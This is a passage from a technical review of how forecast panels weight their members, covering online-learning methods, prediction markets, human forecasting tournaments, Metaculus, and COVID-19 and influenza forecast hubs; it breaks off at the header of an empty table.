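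A member that is left out still needs a recorded loss. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk's solution, the "abstention trick", which treats the absent member as if it had given the panel's own output. The absent member then has no influence on the result and receives the same loss as the panel, so its share of the total weight doesn't rise or fall relative to the panel's performance. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) proves that the panel then does nearly as well as each member on the cases where that member was present. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) combines weather forecasts this way.

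The trick also works for new members. A model that joins after 2,000 cases counts as absent for those cases, so it starts as if it had matched the panel on each one.

But the trick preserves stale credit. A judge that was ahead of the panel when it left is just as far ahead when it returns, even if its developer has replaced the model in the meantime. Combining the trick with Chernov and Zhdanov's discounted losses solves this, because the absent member's lead or deficit is then multiplied by the discount factor λ with each case. At λ = 0.98, about half of it is gone after 34 cases.

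### Wealth as weight

A prediction market sets weights without anyone computing them. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens, and the price serves as the market's probability. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of their money. A trader who believes the probability is p, when the price is m, bets the fraction

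(p − m) / (1 − m)

of its wealth on the event if p is above m, and (m − p)/m against it if p is below. The price at which these bets balance is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose three equally rich traders assign an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the market price is 0.6. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by p/m, where p is the trader's probability and m is the price, and their shares of the money become 50%, 33% and 17%. If it doesn't happen, each trader's wealth is multiplied by (1 − p)/(1 − m), and the shares become 8%, 33% and 58%. This update is Hedge with the log score and η = 1. If all n traders start with equal wealth, the market's total log score is therefore at most ln n worse than the best trader's.

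The market also has Hedge's weakness, because old winnings act as stale credit. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth, and one always forecasts 80% while the other always forecasts 20%. If the event happens in 80% of rounds for the first 500 rounds and in 20% after that, their wealth is equal again, on average, only after another 500 rounds.

Many real bettors reduce risk by staking only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with a belief partway between the trader's own and the market price. Fractional betting also makes a lead built on old winnings easier to overturn. When the first trader holds nearly all the money and the price is close to 80%, full Kelly betting would have the other trader stake 75% of its wealth on each round. If it stakes a fifth of that, it loses 15% of its wealth when the event happens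 and gains 60% when it doesn't. While the event happens in four rounds out of five, the losses and gains nearly cancel, and its wealth declines slowly. Once the event happens in only one round out of five, its wealth grows very fast, and the two traders have equal wealth after about 60 rounds instead of 500.

In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs bet on a repeated event over 150 rounds. When traders bet the full Kelly amount, the price followed the event's frequency over all rounds so far. When they bet a fifth of that amount, the price closely followed a frequency that discounted older results by a factor of 0.96 per round, a half-life of 17 rounds. Wealth stayed more evenly spread, so each new result could still move the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues chose the 0.96 by hand to fit the curve. The event's true probability never changed,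 so the extra movement in the price was noise. Like time decay, fractional betting thus keeps the price responsive to new results but makes it noisier.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten language-model agents traded on 50 questions and carried their wealth from one question to the next, so accurate agents gained influence. But the agents tended to be right or wrong together, depending on how hard the question was. If all traders make the same mistakes, little money changes hands, so wealth is a poor guide to who deserves influence.

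*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) proposes having each model attach a wager to each prediction. The models learn from past payouts how much to wager, using their internal state on the current question. A model's influence then depends more on the current question than on its accumulated wealth, though a wagering policy learned from old payouts can also become outdated.

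Members that want influence may also report dishonestly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies workers who provide preferences for training language models and whose reward is their total weight over time. It proves that a worker can sometimes gain under Hedge by misreporting in the first round. The regret limit still holds, but it compares the panel with the members' reports, which may be worse than their honest opinions.

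### Full and prompt feedback

Hedge, Fixed Share and their discounted versions all need a loss for every active member after each case. A panel that sends each case to a single judge gets a loss only for that judge, which is called bandit feedback. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) states that regret grows in proportion to √(T ln n) with full feedback and √(nT) with bandit feedback. Ignoring constants, the limit on regret for 20 judges is about 2.6 times as large with bandit feedback. The abstention trick doesn't close this gap, because its guarantee covers only the cases a judge was asked about and can't show that the judge would have done well on the others.

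Full feedback sometimes takes less computation than it seems to. In *Not-a-Bandit*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use Hedge to speed up language models. A small "drafter" model guesses the next few words, and the large model checks the guesses all at once. Each large model has seven drafters with different specialities, and the system must choose one at a time. Earlier work treated this choice as a bandit problem. Liu and colleagues instead run all the drafters over text that the large model has already approved, and compute how much of it each would have guessed correctly. This needs no extra calls to the large model. Their system produced text up to 46.1% faster on average than EAGLE-3, a strong single drafter, and up to 83.7% faster in one subject area. Similarly, once a person has labelled a case, a panel of judges can run every judge on it, which adds only computing time.

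Delay weakens the guarantees as well. Liu and colleagues can't score a drafter until the large model has approved several more words, and their limit on average regret grows with the square root of that delay. By the same formula, the limit for a panel that receives one question a day and waits 100 days for each answer would be about ten times as large as with immediate answers.

Tracking can still work with long delays if the change lasts long enough. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a version of Fixed Share that allows for delayed results to combine three forecasts of British inflation 1 to 24 months ahead. The forecasts were based on past inflation, general economic data and millions of individual shop prices. Before 2020, the forecast from past inflation was more accurate than the one from shop prices at every horizon. Afterwards, the shop-price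 forecast was more accurate at nearly every horizon. The algorithm gave it more weight, which peaked in 2023. The combined forecast was about as accurate as the forecast from past inflation before 2020 and more accurate at all 24 horizons afterwards.

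## Old forecasts and old records in human forecasting panels

In a human forecasting panel, a forecast on an open question goes out of date as news comes in. The forecaster's track record goes out of date if the forecaster, the competition or the kind of question changes. Only an old record can produce stale credit, so evidence that a panel should discount old forecasts is not evidence that it should discount old records.

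Suppose that a forecaster with an excellent record gives a candidate a 60% chance in January and never returns to the question. By October the forecast has missed nine months of news and deserves little weight, but the record is as good as it was. A panel can keep the two apart by setting

weight = record weight × 2^(−a/h)

where a is the age of the forecast and h is the half-life of forecasts. With a half-life of 10 days, a 30-day-old forecast from someone with twice the usual record weight counts for 0.25, and one that an ordinary forecaster made today counts for 1. If the better forecaster looks at the question again and confirms the old number, its weight goes back to 2. Applying the same 10-day half-life to records would be a bad mistake. Someone with 100 scored questions a year would have an effective memory of about four questions, and the weights would mostly reflect luck.

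Forecast age also changes how much skill is worth. Let s² be the mean squared error of a person's fresh forecasts, and suppose that each day of missed news adds v. The inverse-error weight of a forecast that is a days old is then proportional to

1 / (s² + va).

Suppose a good forecaster has s² = 1 and an ordinary one has s² = 2, in arbitrary units, and v is 0.1. When both forecasts are fresh, the good forecaster gets twice the weight. When both are 30 days old, the ratio is only 1.25, because missed news makes up most of the error. If only the good forecaster's forecast is 30 days old, the ordinary forecaster should get twice the weight. Old forecasts also miss the same news, so their errors are correlated and ten of them are much less informative than ten independent ones.

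### Polls against markets

The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters, used both kinds of weight. It competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned people to prediction markets or to prediction polls, in which they stated probabilities and received Brier scores. Some poll members worked alone and others in teams of up to 15 people, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

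Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. The team polls beat the markets once the researchers combined the forecasts with three ingredients: temporal decay, which favors recent forecasts on an open question, weights based on past performance, and recalibration. Recalibration adjusts the combined probability, typically by moving it away from 50%. A common formula is

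pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

with a above 1. At a = 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The argument for doing this is that forecasters often hold different pieces of evidence, and a plain average understates what the pieces imply together.

The winning combination used all three ingredients, so its win over the markets doesn't show how much the track records contributed. Some of the markets' lead over the simple mean probably came from freshness too, since a price reflects the latest trades and a simple mean can include forecasts that nobody has updated for weeks. However, the polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long questions, when no forecast is old. Temporal decay can't have contributed much there, so the advantage more likely came from teamwork, track records or recalibration.

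*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) gives more direct evidence for using records. Budescu and Chen measured how much each person had contributed to the group's accuracy, removed the people who had made it worse, and weighted the rest. This method beat unweighted averages in data from 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 events.

### How long human skill lasts

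Weighting forecasters by their records is useful only if past accuracy predicts later accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) tested this in a later IARPA tournament. The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions and 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts. The second, in 2019, had 398 questions and 547 paid online workers. Everyone first took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge, so the study could compare test scores with track records as ways of spotting good forecasters.

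In the first season, people's accuracy on the 94 questions that resolved first had a correlation of between 0.36 and 0.40 with their accuracy on the other 94, depending on how the researchers measured it. That is much lower than the correlation of 0.70 between neighbouring seasons in the tournament described earlier, but these records were short. The volunteers answered 14 questions on average, about seven in each half. If nobody's skill changed, the correlation would equal F, the factor in the shrinkage formula. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore consistent with noisy scores and perfectly stable skill, in which case doubling the length of the records would raise it to about 0.57.

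Before any question had resolved, the tests and personal details such as education explained 14% of the differences between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second. Past performance became the better predictor in both seasons after only 20 questions had resolved. A model that used all the information explained 57% of the differences after 80 questions had resolved in the first season, and 53% after 200 had resolved in the second.

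"Past performance" included how active people were. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the best single predictor of a volunteer's later accuracy was the number of forecasts they had made, partly because it reflected how often they updated. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts a session, so they differed less in activity, and among them past accuracy was the best predictor of performance from the start.

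Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu also turned the predictions into weights. In the first season they scored people on the first 60 questions, fitted their models on the next 64 and tested the weighted forecasts on the last 64. This tested the weights on later questions, whereas the studies of AI panels split their questions at random. Every weighted combination beat the unweighted one, though only by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations. More refined measures of skill added little. Any reasonable way of separating good forecasters from bad ones therefore gives a panel most of the benefit of weighting, which fits the forecast combination puzzle.

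Those tests cover a few months. For longer periods, the best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project's elite forecasters, the top 2% of each season. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compares the fourth-season forecasts of elite forecasters, selected on results from the first three seasons, with those of crowds about three times as large. The elite groups were more accurate in both polls and markets, and their advantage was substantially bigger than the difference in accuracy between polls and markets. People who had earned elite status by trading also did as well in a poll as those who had earned it in polls, so past performance remained informative over time and even after a change of task.

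The comparison probably overstates the value of the record. The larger crowds included newcomers with no record, and the elite forecasters knew the project had selected them, which may have made them try harder. Teamwork is a less likely explanation, since the advantage also appeared in markets, where people traded individually. The study doesn't show how well a record from the first season alone would have predicted results in the fourth, so it doesn't establish what half-life human records should have, though it suggests years rather than weeks. A record stays useful that long only if the forecaster remains the same person, so the finding doesn't carry over to an AI forecaster whose developer replaces the model.

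Among forecasters outside the elite, market earnings were less consistent from season to season than Brier scores. Atanasov and colleagues had expected this because a single large bet can decide a trader's result. Where wealth determines a forecaster's weight, that weight can therefore reflect more luck than one based on scored probabilities.

### Metaculus

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, shows a "community prediction" for each question. It keeps each person's latest forecast, orders the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to

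exp(√n).

The community prediction is the weighted median. With 100 forecasters, the 12 most recent forecasts have half the total weight. With 400, the 26 most recent do, so the number of people who must change their minds to move the prediction grows roughly with the square root of the crowd's size. One person's error can't move the prediction far, but a real shift in opinion shows up before most forecasters have updated.

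The formula reduces a forecast's weight based on the number of newer forecasts rather than the number of days, so a forecast on a quiet question can keep its weight for months. Metaculus now also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or confirms it, according to its *FAQ*. For a two-year question, that is 73 days. Users can change the percentage, and a withdrawn forecast still counts towards their scores for the time it was active.

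Neither rule uses track records, so the site's main forecast discounts old forecasts but gives no credit for past accuracy. For years the site also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which weighted and calibrated users according to their past forecasts. It was usually slightly more accurate than the community prediction. For questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. Over all questions that had resolved by March 2023, scored across the whole time they were open, the figures were 0.120 and 0.126. The gap was much wider for questions about artificial intelligence, at 0.168 against 0.237, but only a few dozen of those had resolved. Metaculus retired the method in November 2024 and now shows its output only in a tool for comparing ways of combining forecasts.

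Even the small lead may not have come from weighting people by their records, because the method also corrected the crowd's overall confidence. That correction can go stale too. By the site's measure, the crowd was underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by only 4% afterward. A panel that used the early questions to decide how far to push its forecasts away from 50% would have pushed the later ones too far, even if it had ranked every forecaster correctly.

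Metaculus applies time decay to records in one place, the ranking of users by their medals. A gold medal is worth 10 points, a silver 4 and a bronze 1, and the points halve every year, so a four-year-old gold counts for less than a new bronze. That may be a sensible way to reward people who are still active, but as a measure of skill it would discard a lot of good evidence. For someone who answers 50 questions a year, the effective memory would be about 72 questions, and even 100 were too few for a reliable ranking in MacKay's example.

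### When timing looks like skill

Forecasts tend to get easier as a question nears its resolution, as Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023) point out for stock prices in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*. This complicates any claim about elite forecasters, because the early research on superforecasters ranked people by an average Brier score counted from the day of their first forecast, so people could improve their rank by waiting to make one.

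Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the expected Brier score of any competent forecast falls steadily from 0.25 on the first day to 0 on the last. One person forecasts from the start, updates daily, and averages 0.125. Another, equally skilled, joins halfway through and averages 0.0625. Inverse-error weights would give the latecomer two thirds of the influence just for joining late. The abstention trick from online learning removes the difference by giving the latecomer the other person's scores for the first 50 days, so that both average 0.125.

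The distortion is big enough to matter in real data. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu compared three measures of past accuracy, all of which adjusted for question difficulty. The first ignored timing. The second adjusted for the time left until resolution. The third also adjusted for time, and used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to give more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from poor ones. The table shows how much of the variation in later accuracy the model using each measure explained. Every model also included test results and personal details.

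| Measure of past accuracy | First season, 80 questions | Second season, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores timing | 34% | 41% |
| Adjusts for timing | 41% | 48% |
| Item response theory | 57% | 53% |

Some of the gain from the second measure may come from shrinkage, which that model also applies to each person's score. But skill clearly remains after the adjustment, so timing can't explain all of the elite forecasters' advantage.

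People who update often have fresher forecasts and so better scores. If a panel gives them extra weight for their records and also discounts old forecasts, it rewards freshness twice. The panel can partly avoid this by comparing forecasts that stood at the same moment, as Metaculus does in its "peer scores", but someone who updated yesterday will still look better than someone who last updated a month ago. To remove that advantage, the panel would have to compare forecasts of the same age.

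Differences in the age of forecasts can also hide the benefit of choosing skilled forecasters. On Metaculus questions with at least 100 forecasters, panels of the 5 to 30 people with the best records did worse on average than the whole crowd. The panels may have done worse because their forecasts were older, because they had fewer members or because past scores were a poor guide, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations. A panel of ten can go for weeks without a new forecast, while a crowd of several hundred gets them constantly. The site's weighting formula also discounts old forecasts less in a small panel. Among ten forecasters, the oldest forecast has about a ninth of the newest one's weight, but among 100 it has about one part in 8,000.

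### Discounting from the last piece of news

Most rules for discounting old forecasts work at a fixed pace, but news comes in bursts. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, instead estimate when the crowd last changed its mind, and discount the forecasts from before that moment. The method has four steps:

1. Put the forecasts in order of arrival, and assume a one-in-ten chance that opinion changed between any forecast and the next. By itself, this assumption amounts to exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9 per forecast.
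2. For every possible time of the latest change, sort the forecasts before it and after it into five equal ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. A split is more plausible if the forecasts on each side of it are bunched together.
3. Combine the two to get the probability that the latest change happened at each time.
4. Give each forecast a weight equal to the probability that the latest change came before it, and take the weighted median.

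The second step can quickly outweigh the first. When four forecasts follow a supposed change, the formula makes them 24 times as probable if they all fall in one range as if they fall in four different ranges.

One of the paper's examples has three candidate times, with probabilities of 0.5%, 96% and 4%. Forecasts made between the first and second get a weight of 0.005, those made between the second and third get 0.96, and later ones get the full weight of 1. Real questions are less clear-cut. When Metaculus asked whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, many new forecasts arrived in early August 2017, and they were higher than previous ones. Two months later, the method gave forecasts made after that burst weights of 0.8 to 1, and earlier ones less than 0.25.

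Hassoun and colleagues tested Kairosis on 650 Metaculus questions, averaging 893 forecasts each, and scored the weighted medians at three points in each question's lifetime.

| Weights on past forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Kairosis | 0.137 |
| Equal | 0.143 |
| Newest 20% only | 0.143 |
| Exponential, factor 0.9 per forecast | 0.151 |

Kairosis lowered the Brier score by about 4% compared with equal weights, a small but statistically clear gain. Exponential discounting did worse than equal weights. It used a factor of 0.9, which Hassoun and colleagues call near-optimal. That factor gives an effective memory of ten forecasts, so nearly all of the crowd's forecasts got little weight. A slower rate would approach equal weights, which scored 0.143, so the result counts against this rate and not against exponential decay in general. Kairosis starts from the same rate but does much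 better because it keeps older forecasts when opinion hasn't changed.

Kairosis detects changes in opinion, which aren't always improvements. On some questions the crowd moved sharply in the wrong direction, and so did the Kairosis forecast. The method also doesn't address stale credit, because the data didn't identify the forecasters and so their records couldn't be used. In principle, the same calculation could detect changes in a forecaster's skill from their scored results, using right and wrong in place of the five ranges, but few people have enough resolved forecasts for that to work.

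### Experts who have just been right

By contrast, Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, used very short records. Their forecasts came from a European Central Bank survey that has asked professional forecasters about growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area every quarter since 1999. Ren and Wang gave Qwen, a Chinese language model, the experts' forecasts and the true values for the past three quarters and asked it for a combined forecast. They instructed it to weight experts by their past accuracy, correct for experts who react late, and account for recent trends.

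For forecasts one year ahead, the model's percentage errors were about 11% smaller than those of the simple average. The reduction was about 23% for growth and 6% for unemployment, with no clear difference for inflation. Two years ahead, the overall advantage was no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, had a weaker advantage one year ahead and none two years ahead.

It is doubtful that favoring the experts who had just been right produced these gains. Qwen's explanation of its forecast for the last quarter of 1999 described giving more weight to experts whose previous forecasts had been close to the true value of 3.1, and less to two who had missed it badly. But this is a single case, and a model's explanation may not match how it reached its forecast. Removing the instruction about past accuracy made the overall advantage statistically insignificant, but so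 did removing either of the other two instructions. The instruction about trends also lets the model move away from the experts' forecasts altogether, which reweighting them could not do.

Three results are also very little evidence for setting weights. By the formula for the chance error of estimated weights, the weights for two equally good experts would typically differ from the correct value of 0.5 by about 0.29. With one-year forecasts, even the newest forecast that can be scored is already a year old.

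The model's training data may also have included some of the answers. The prompt gave the date of each forecast, and official figures for most of the period were public before Qwen's developers trained it. Ren and Wang did not test whether the model had memorized them. A stronger test would use only quarters after the model's training data ends and compare its forecasts with those from fixed weights based on the same three quarters.

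## Weights that lagged behind events in COVID-19 forecasting

Good human forecasters seem to keep their skill for years, but the most accurate COVID-19 forecasting model one month was sometimes the least accurate the next. The pandemic also provided the clearest field test of weights based on recent results, because dozens of teams forecast the same numbers every week and the true figures followed soon afterwards.

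From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from teams in universities, government and industry. The teams predicted how many COVID-19 deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks, and from July 2020 they predicted cases too. Every Monday the hub combined the forecasts into one, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in its official communications. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes the hub's attempts to give more weight to teams with better records.

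Each forecast was a set of quantiles. The 90% quantile, for instance, is a number that the outcome should stay below nine times out of ten. The hub used the weighted interval score, which averages a penalty over all the quantiles. For a quantile q at level τ and an outcome y, the penalty is

2τ(y − q) if y is above q, and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

If the 90% quantile is 1,000 cases, the penalty is 180 for an outcome of 1,100 and 20 for an outcome of 900. Ray and colleagues scored each pair of members on the forecasts they had in common, so that they could compare members that had answered different questions. They then rescaled the results so that lower scores are better and a simple baseline, which predicts that the latest weekly count will continue, has a relative score of 1.

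### The hub's weights

The weight of member i was

wᵢ = exp(−θrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θrⱼ)

where r is a member's relative score over the last 12 weeks. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the θ that would have given the panel its best score over those weeks. At θ = 0 all weights are equal. At θ = 5, three members with relative scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. The formula resembles exponential weights, but r is an average rather than a running total.

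The panel included only the ten members with the best relative scores, and it used the weighted median of their forecasts for each quantile. Ray and colleagues also tested a weighted mean. They tried windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks, as well as the full history, on forecasts made before May 2021. The middle lengths seemed slightly better, but the differences were small.

On May 3, 2021, the researchers fixed the settings at ten members and 12 weeks, then tested them unchanged until March 14, 2022. They calculated every weight from earlier results, before anyone knew the outcomes it would be applied to.

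### Better for deaths, worse for cases

Before May 2021, weighting by past performance had beaten equal weights for both deaths and cases. In the new test it won only for deaths, where the weighted median beat the plain median of all members in nearly every week. It lost badly for cases, where the weighted median's average score was about 2,387 points worse than the plain median's, and the weighted mean's was about 2,005 points worse.

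Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because cases rise first, so a model can use reported cases as an early warning. Case forecasters had no comparable signal. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, which evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts, reports that when the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the true number of cases.

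A few models, notably Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, forecast deaths well throughout, and weighting by past performance identified them. The case forecasters with the best records were often models that simply extended the latest trend, which works in most weeks but fails when the trend turns.

Weighting did work for cases for many months, while a model called LNQ-ens1 was taking part. In April 2021, Ray, Brooks and colleagues reported that this model's weight had peaked at 67% under an earlier version of the weighting. LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, and much of its weight shifted to Karlen-pypm, which was less reliable for cases than for deaths. The benefit of weighting had depended heavily on one model, and the formula could not detect that the next in line was less dependable.

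### Credit that came too late

In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub that predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then kept predicting growth as the wave began to subside, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The panel had increased its weight just as its accuracy fell. The same thing happened with the Omicron wave in January 2022, when JHUAPL-Bucky gained weight for being one of the few models to capture the rise, then overshot near the peak.

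A simple example shows how delayed scoring causes this. Suppose one of ten members has a relative score of 0.5 for the first four weeks of a wave, 2 for the next four, and 1 at all other times. The other nine always score 1, and θ is 3. All forecasts are for four weeks ahead, so the panel can score them only after four weeks.

| Week of the wave | Member's relative score that week | Its weight with a 4-week window | Its weight with a 12-week window |
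|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 33% | 15% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.6% | 6% |

The member gets no extra weight while it is twice as good as the others, then gets its highest weight when it is twice as bad. Once it is back to normal, it gets almost no weight. The shorter window makes all these errors larger because the weights respond more strongly to results that are no longer informative. If the panel could score forecasts immediately, the member would lose its advantage by the third bad week, even with the 4-week window. The hub's delay was between these two cases, since it could score one-week forecasts after a week.

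This is stale credit, even though the results behind it are only weeks old. Time decay can't remove it, because the misleading results are the newest available. Discounting older results more quickly helps only when a change in performance lasts clearly longer than the wait for results.

Weighting hurt accuracy mostly around turning points. Ray and colleagues examined forecasts made one week before each of 159 local peaks in the states' weekly case counts. The weighted panel was more accurate than the plain median for the peak week, but overshot by much more in the weeks after it. At 146 peaks in deaths, the two were about equally accurate.

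Ray and colleagues also used the outcomes to calculate which weights would have been best each week. These ideal weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next. The weights the panel could actually compute changed much more slowly, partly because neighboring 12-week windows share 11 weeks of data. The weak correlation probably makes skill seem to change faster than it did, since the best weights for a single week also fit chance errors, and two similar models can swap weights with little effect on the score. Still, one week's ideal weights would have given the panel little information about the next week's. In the April 2021 report, weights trained on the full history had a better average score than weights trained on four weeks, for both deaths and cases, though the difference for cases was small.

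### Caps, medians and first reports

In January 2022 Ray and colleagues tested a limit on any one member's weight. They allowed only values of θ that kept every weight below the limit, which moves the whole panel towards equal weights instead of cutting only the largest. If one member has a relative score of 0.4 and nine others have 1, θ = 5 gives the leader 69% of the weight. A limit of 30% forces θ down to about 2.25.

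For cases, limits of 20% to 30% worked best and greatly improved the average score, mostly around the peaks. For deaths, a limit of 30% or more made little difference, because a single member rarely had that much weight. A limit of 10%, which amounts to equal weights for the ten selected members, was too strict for both. Ray and colleagues chose the limits after seeing the Delta wave, so these results are weaker evidence than the main test. The hub adopted the weighted median for deaths in November 2021 and added a 30% limit in January 2022.

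The median deals with a different problem, extreme forecasts. In February 2021 Ohio reported a backlog of old deaths in a single week, and about a third of the forecasts then predicted far more deaths than the state had ever recorded. The plain median remained sensible, but a weighted mean became absurd even though it gave the extreme forecasts little weight. A weighted median can't prevent late credit, though. A member with more than half the weight effectively decides it alone, as the strongest judge does in the three-judge panel. If each member's weight is limited to 30%, the others can always outvote it.

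Screening out extreme forecasts beforehand would be risky. When case numbers began to grow exponentially, at most two models predicted the growth accurately, and a filter might well have removed their forecasts.

Track records are also only as reliable as the figures used to score them, which health agencies often revise. These revisions can greatly change which members look good, so Ray and colleagues computed all weights from the data available on the day of the forecast. A study that computes past weights from corrected data uses information that nobody had at the time, which can make the weights look better than they would have been in practice.

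### Weaker results in Europe

With the same settings, Ray and colleagues found that weighting did worse than the plain median in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, for deaths as well as cases. Missing forecasts may explain this more than outdated records do. About half of the European members covered only a few countries, so in many places only a few of the ten selected members had submitted forecasts. The panel then rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 100%. If only members with 30%, 10% and 10% remain, the first gets 60%, so a limit on weights has to apply after the rescaling.

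Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, weighted all members by the inverse of their relative scores, without time decay, instead of selecting ten. The table shows the panel's error relative to the baseline, averaged over forecasts for 32 countries.

| Forecast | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Plain median | Weighted median |
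|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

For deaths one week ahead, weighting greatly improved the mean, which had done badly, probably by reducing the influence of members that produced extreme forecasts. The unweighted median, which uses no track records, did even better. Four weeks ahead, weighting made the median worse for both deaths and cases.

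In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) studied the same hub using short records instead, treating five countries separately. Each week they selected the 3, 5, 8 or 10 members with the best scores over the previous four weeks and combined them with equal or inverse-score weights. On average, these combinations did about as well as the plain median of all members. For deaths they more often did worse, the opposite of the American result. Chance may explain much of the difference, because four weeks in one country provide only a handful of scores per member, whereas the American weights pooled results from all the states. Becker and colleagues found a clearer benefit from having more members, with the largest gains usually between two and four.

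### Studies that favored weighting

The best evidence for using long performance records comes from Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*. In an earlier study of 40 weeks up to January 2021, they found that weighted methods forecast cumulative deaths most accurately overall. The 2022 study extends the comparison to more than 80 weeks and adds weekly deaths. The weights are inversely proportional to each ensemble member's average past error, and all past weeks count equally.

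For weekly deaths, these weights improved the 95% intervals by 12% compared with the plain mean, while the plain median improved them by 8%. Across all intervals, the median did better, with a 7% improvement against 4% for the weights. For cumulative deaths, the median improved the forecasts much more than the weights did, by 43% against 23%, because extreme forecasts can still distort a weighted mean.

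For weekly deaths, one version of the method added a setting for how strongly to favor the best members and re-estimated it as the record grew. This version was 6% better than the plain mean in the first half of the test and 3% worse in the second. Taylor and Taylor found this surprising, since more data should have improved the estimate. Always using the member with the best record so far was 13% worse than the mean in the first half and 30% worse in the second. Both declines are consistent with long records having gone stale, but the hub's membership also changed. Taylor and Taylor scored everything against figures as they stood in January 2022, so their weights also benefited from later corrections.

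Cooke's classical model, a method for weighting human experts, judges members by whether their stated uncertainty is right. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, applied it to 22 models' forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead in 2021. Five quantiles divide each forecast into six ranges, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the outcomes. A member's calibration C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss these shares by at least as much through chance. Its information I is higher when its forecasts are narrower. The weight is then proportional to

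C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise,

with α chosen to give the panel the best combined score.

Calibration dominates the score that combines it with information, because calibration can vary by several orders of magnitude, while information rarely varies more than threefold. Colonna and colleagues tested whether each panel's forecasts were statistically consistent with the outcomes in 49 states. The hub's official forecast, which was a plain median for most of that year, failed the test in 12 states, and the panel with Cooke's weights failed in none. An equally weighted average of the members' probability distributions failed in almost three quarters of the states. But the hub's forecast had the higher median combined score across states, at 0.32 against 0.21 for the panel with Cooke's weights.

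This doesn't show that Cooke's weights would have worked in real time because, according to the study's formulas, each state's weights came from the same weeks used to test them. A member could get credit in March for its accuracy in October. Colonna and colleagues note that they did not study how performance changed over the year, and that the teams kept changing their models.

The calibration score is also very sensitive to the length of the record. It depends on a chi-squared statistic, a measure of mismatch that doubles if the same pattern of errors continues for twice as many weeks. When the statistic rises from 10 to 20, C falls from 0.075 to 0.001, and the member loses about 98% of its unscaled weight even though its forecasts are no worse. A panel that uses Cooke's method on a continuing stream of forecasts would therefore need a window or a discount factor. Otherwise, a model that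 had corrected an early fault could remain excluded for a long time.

### Influenza since 2022

The CDC also runs a forecasting hub for influenza. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested the COVID-19 hub's weighting formula, with a 30% limit, on forecasts of influenza hospital admissions over three seasons. They compared windows of 2, 4 and 6 weeks. The table gives the weighted median's error divided by the plain median's, so values below 1 favor weighting.

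| Forecasts and window | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
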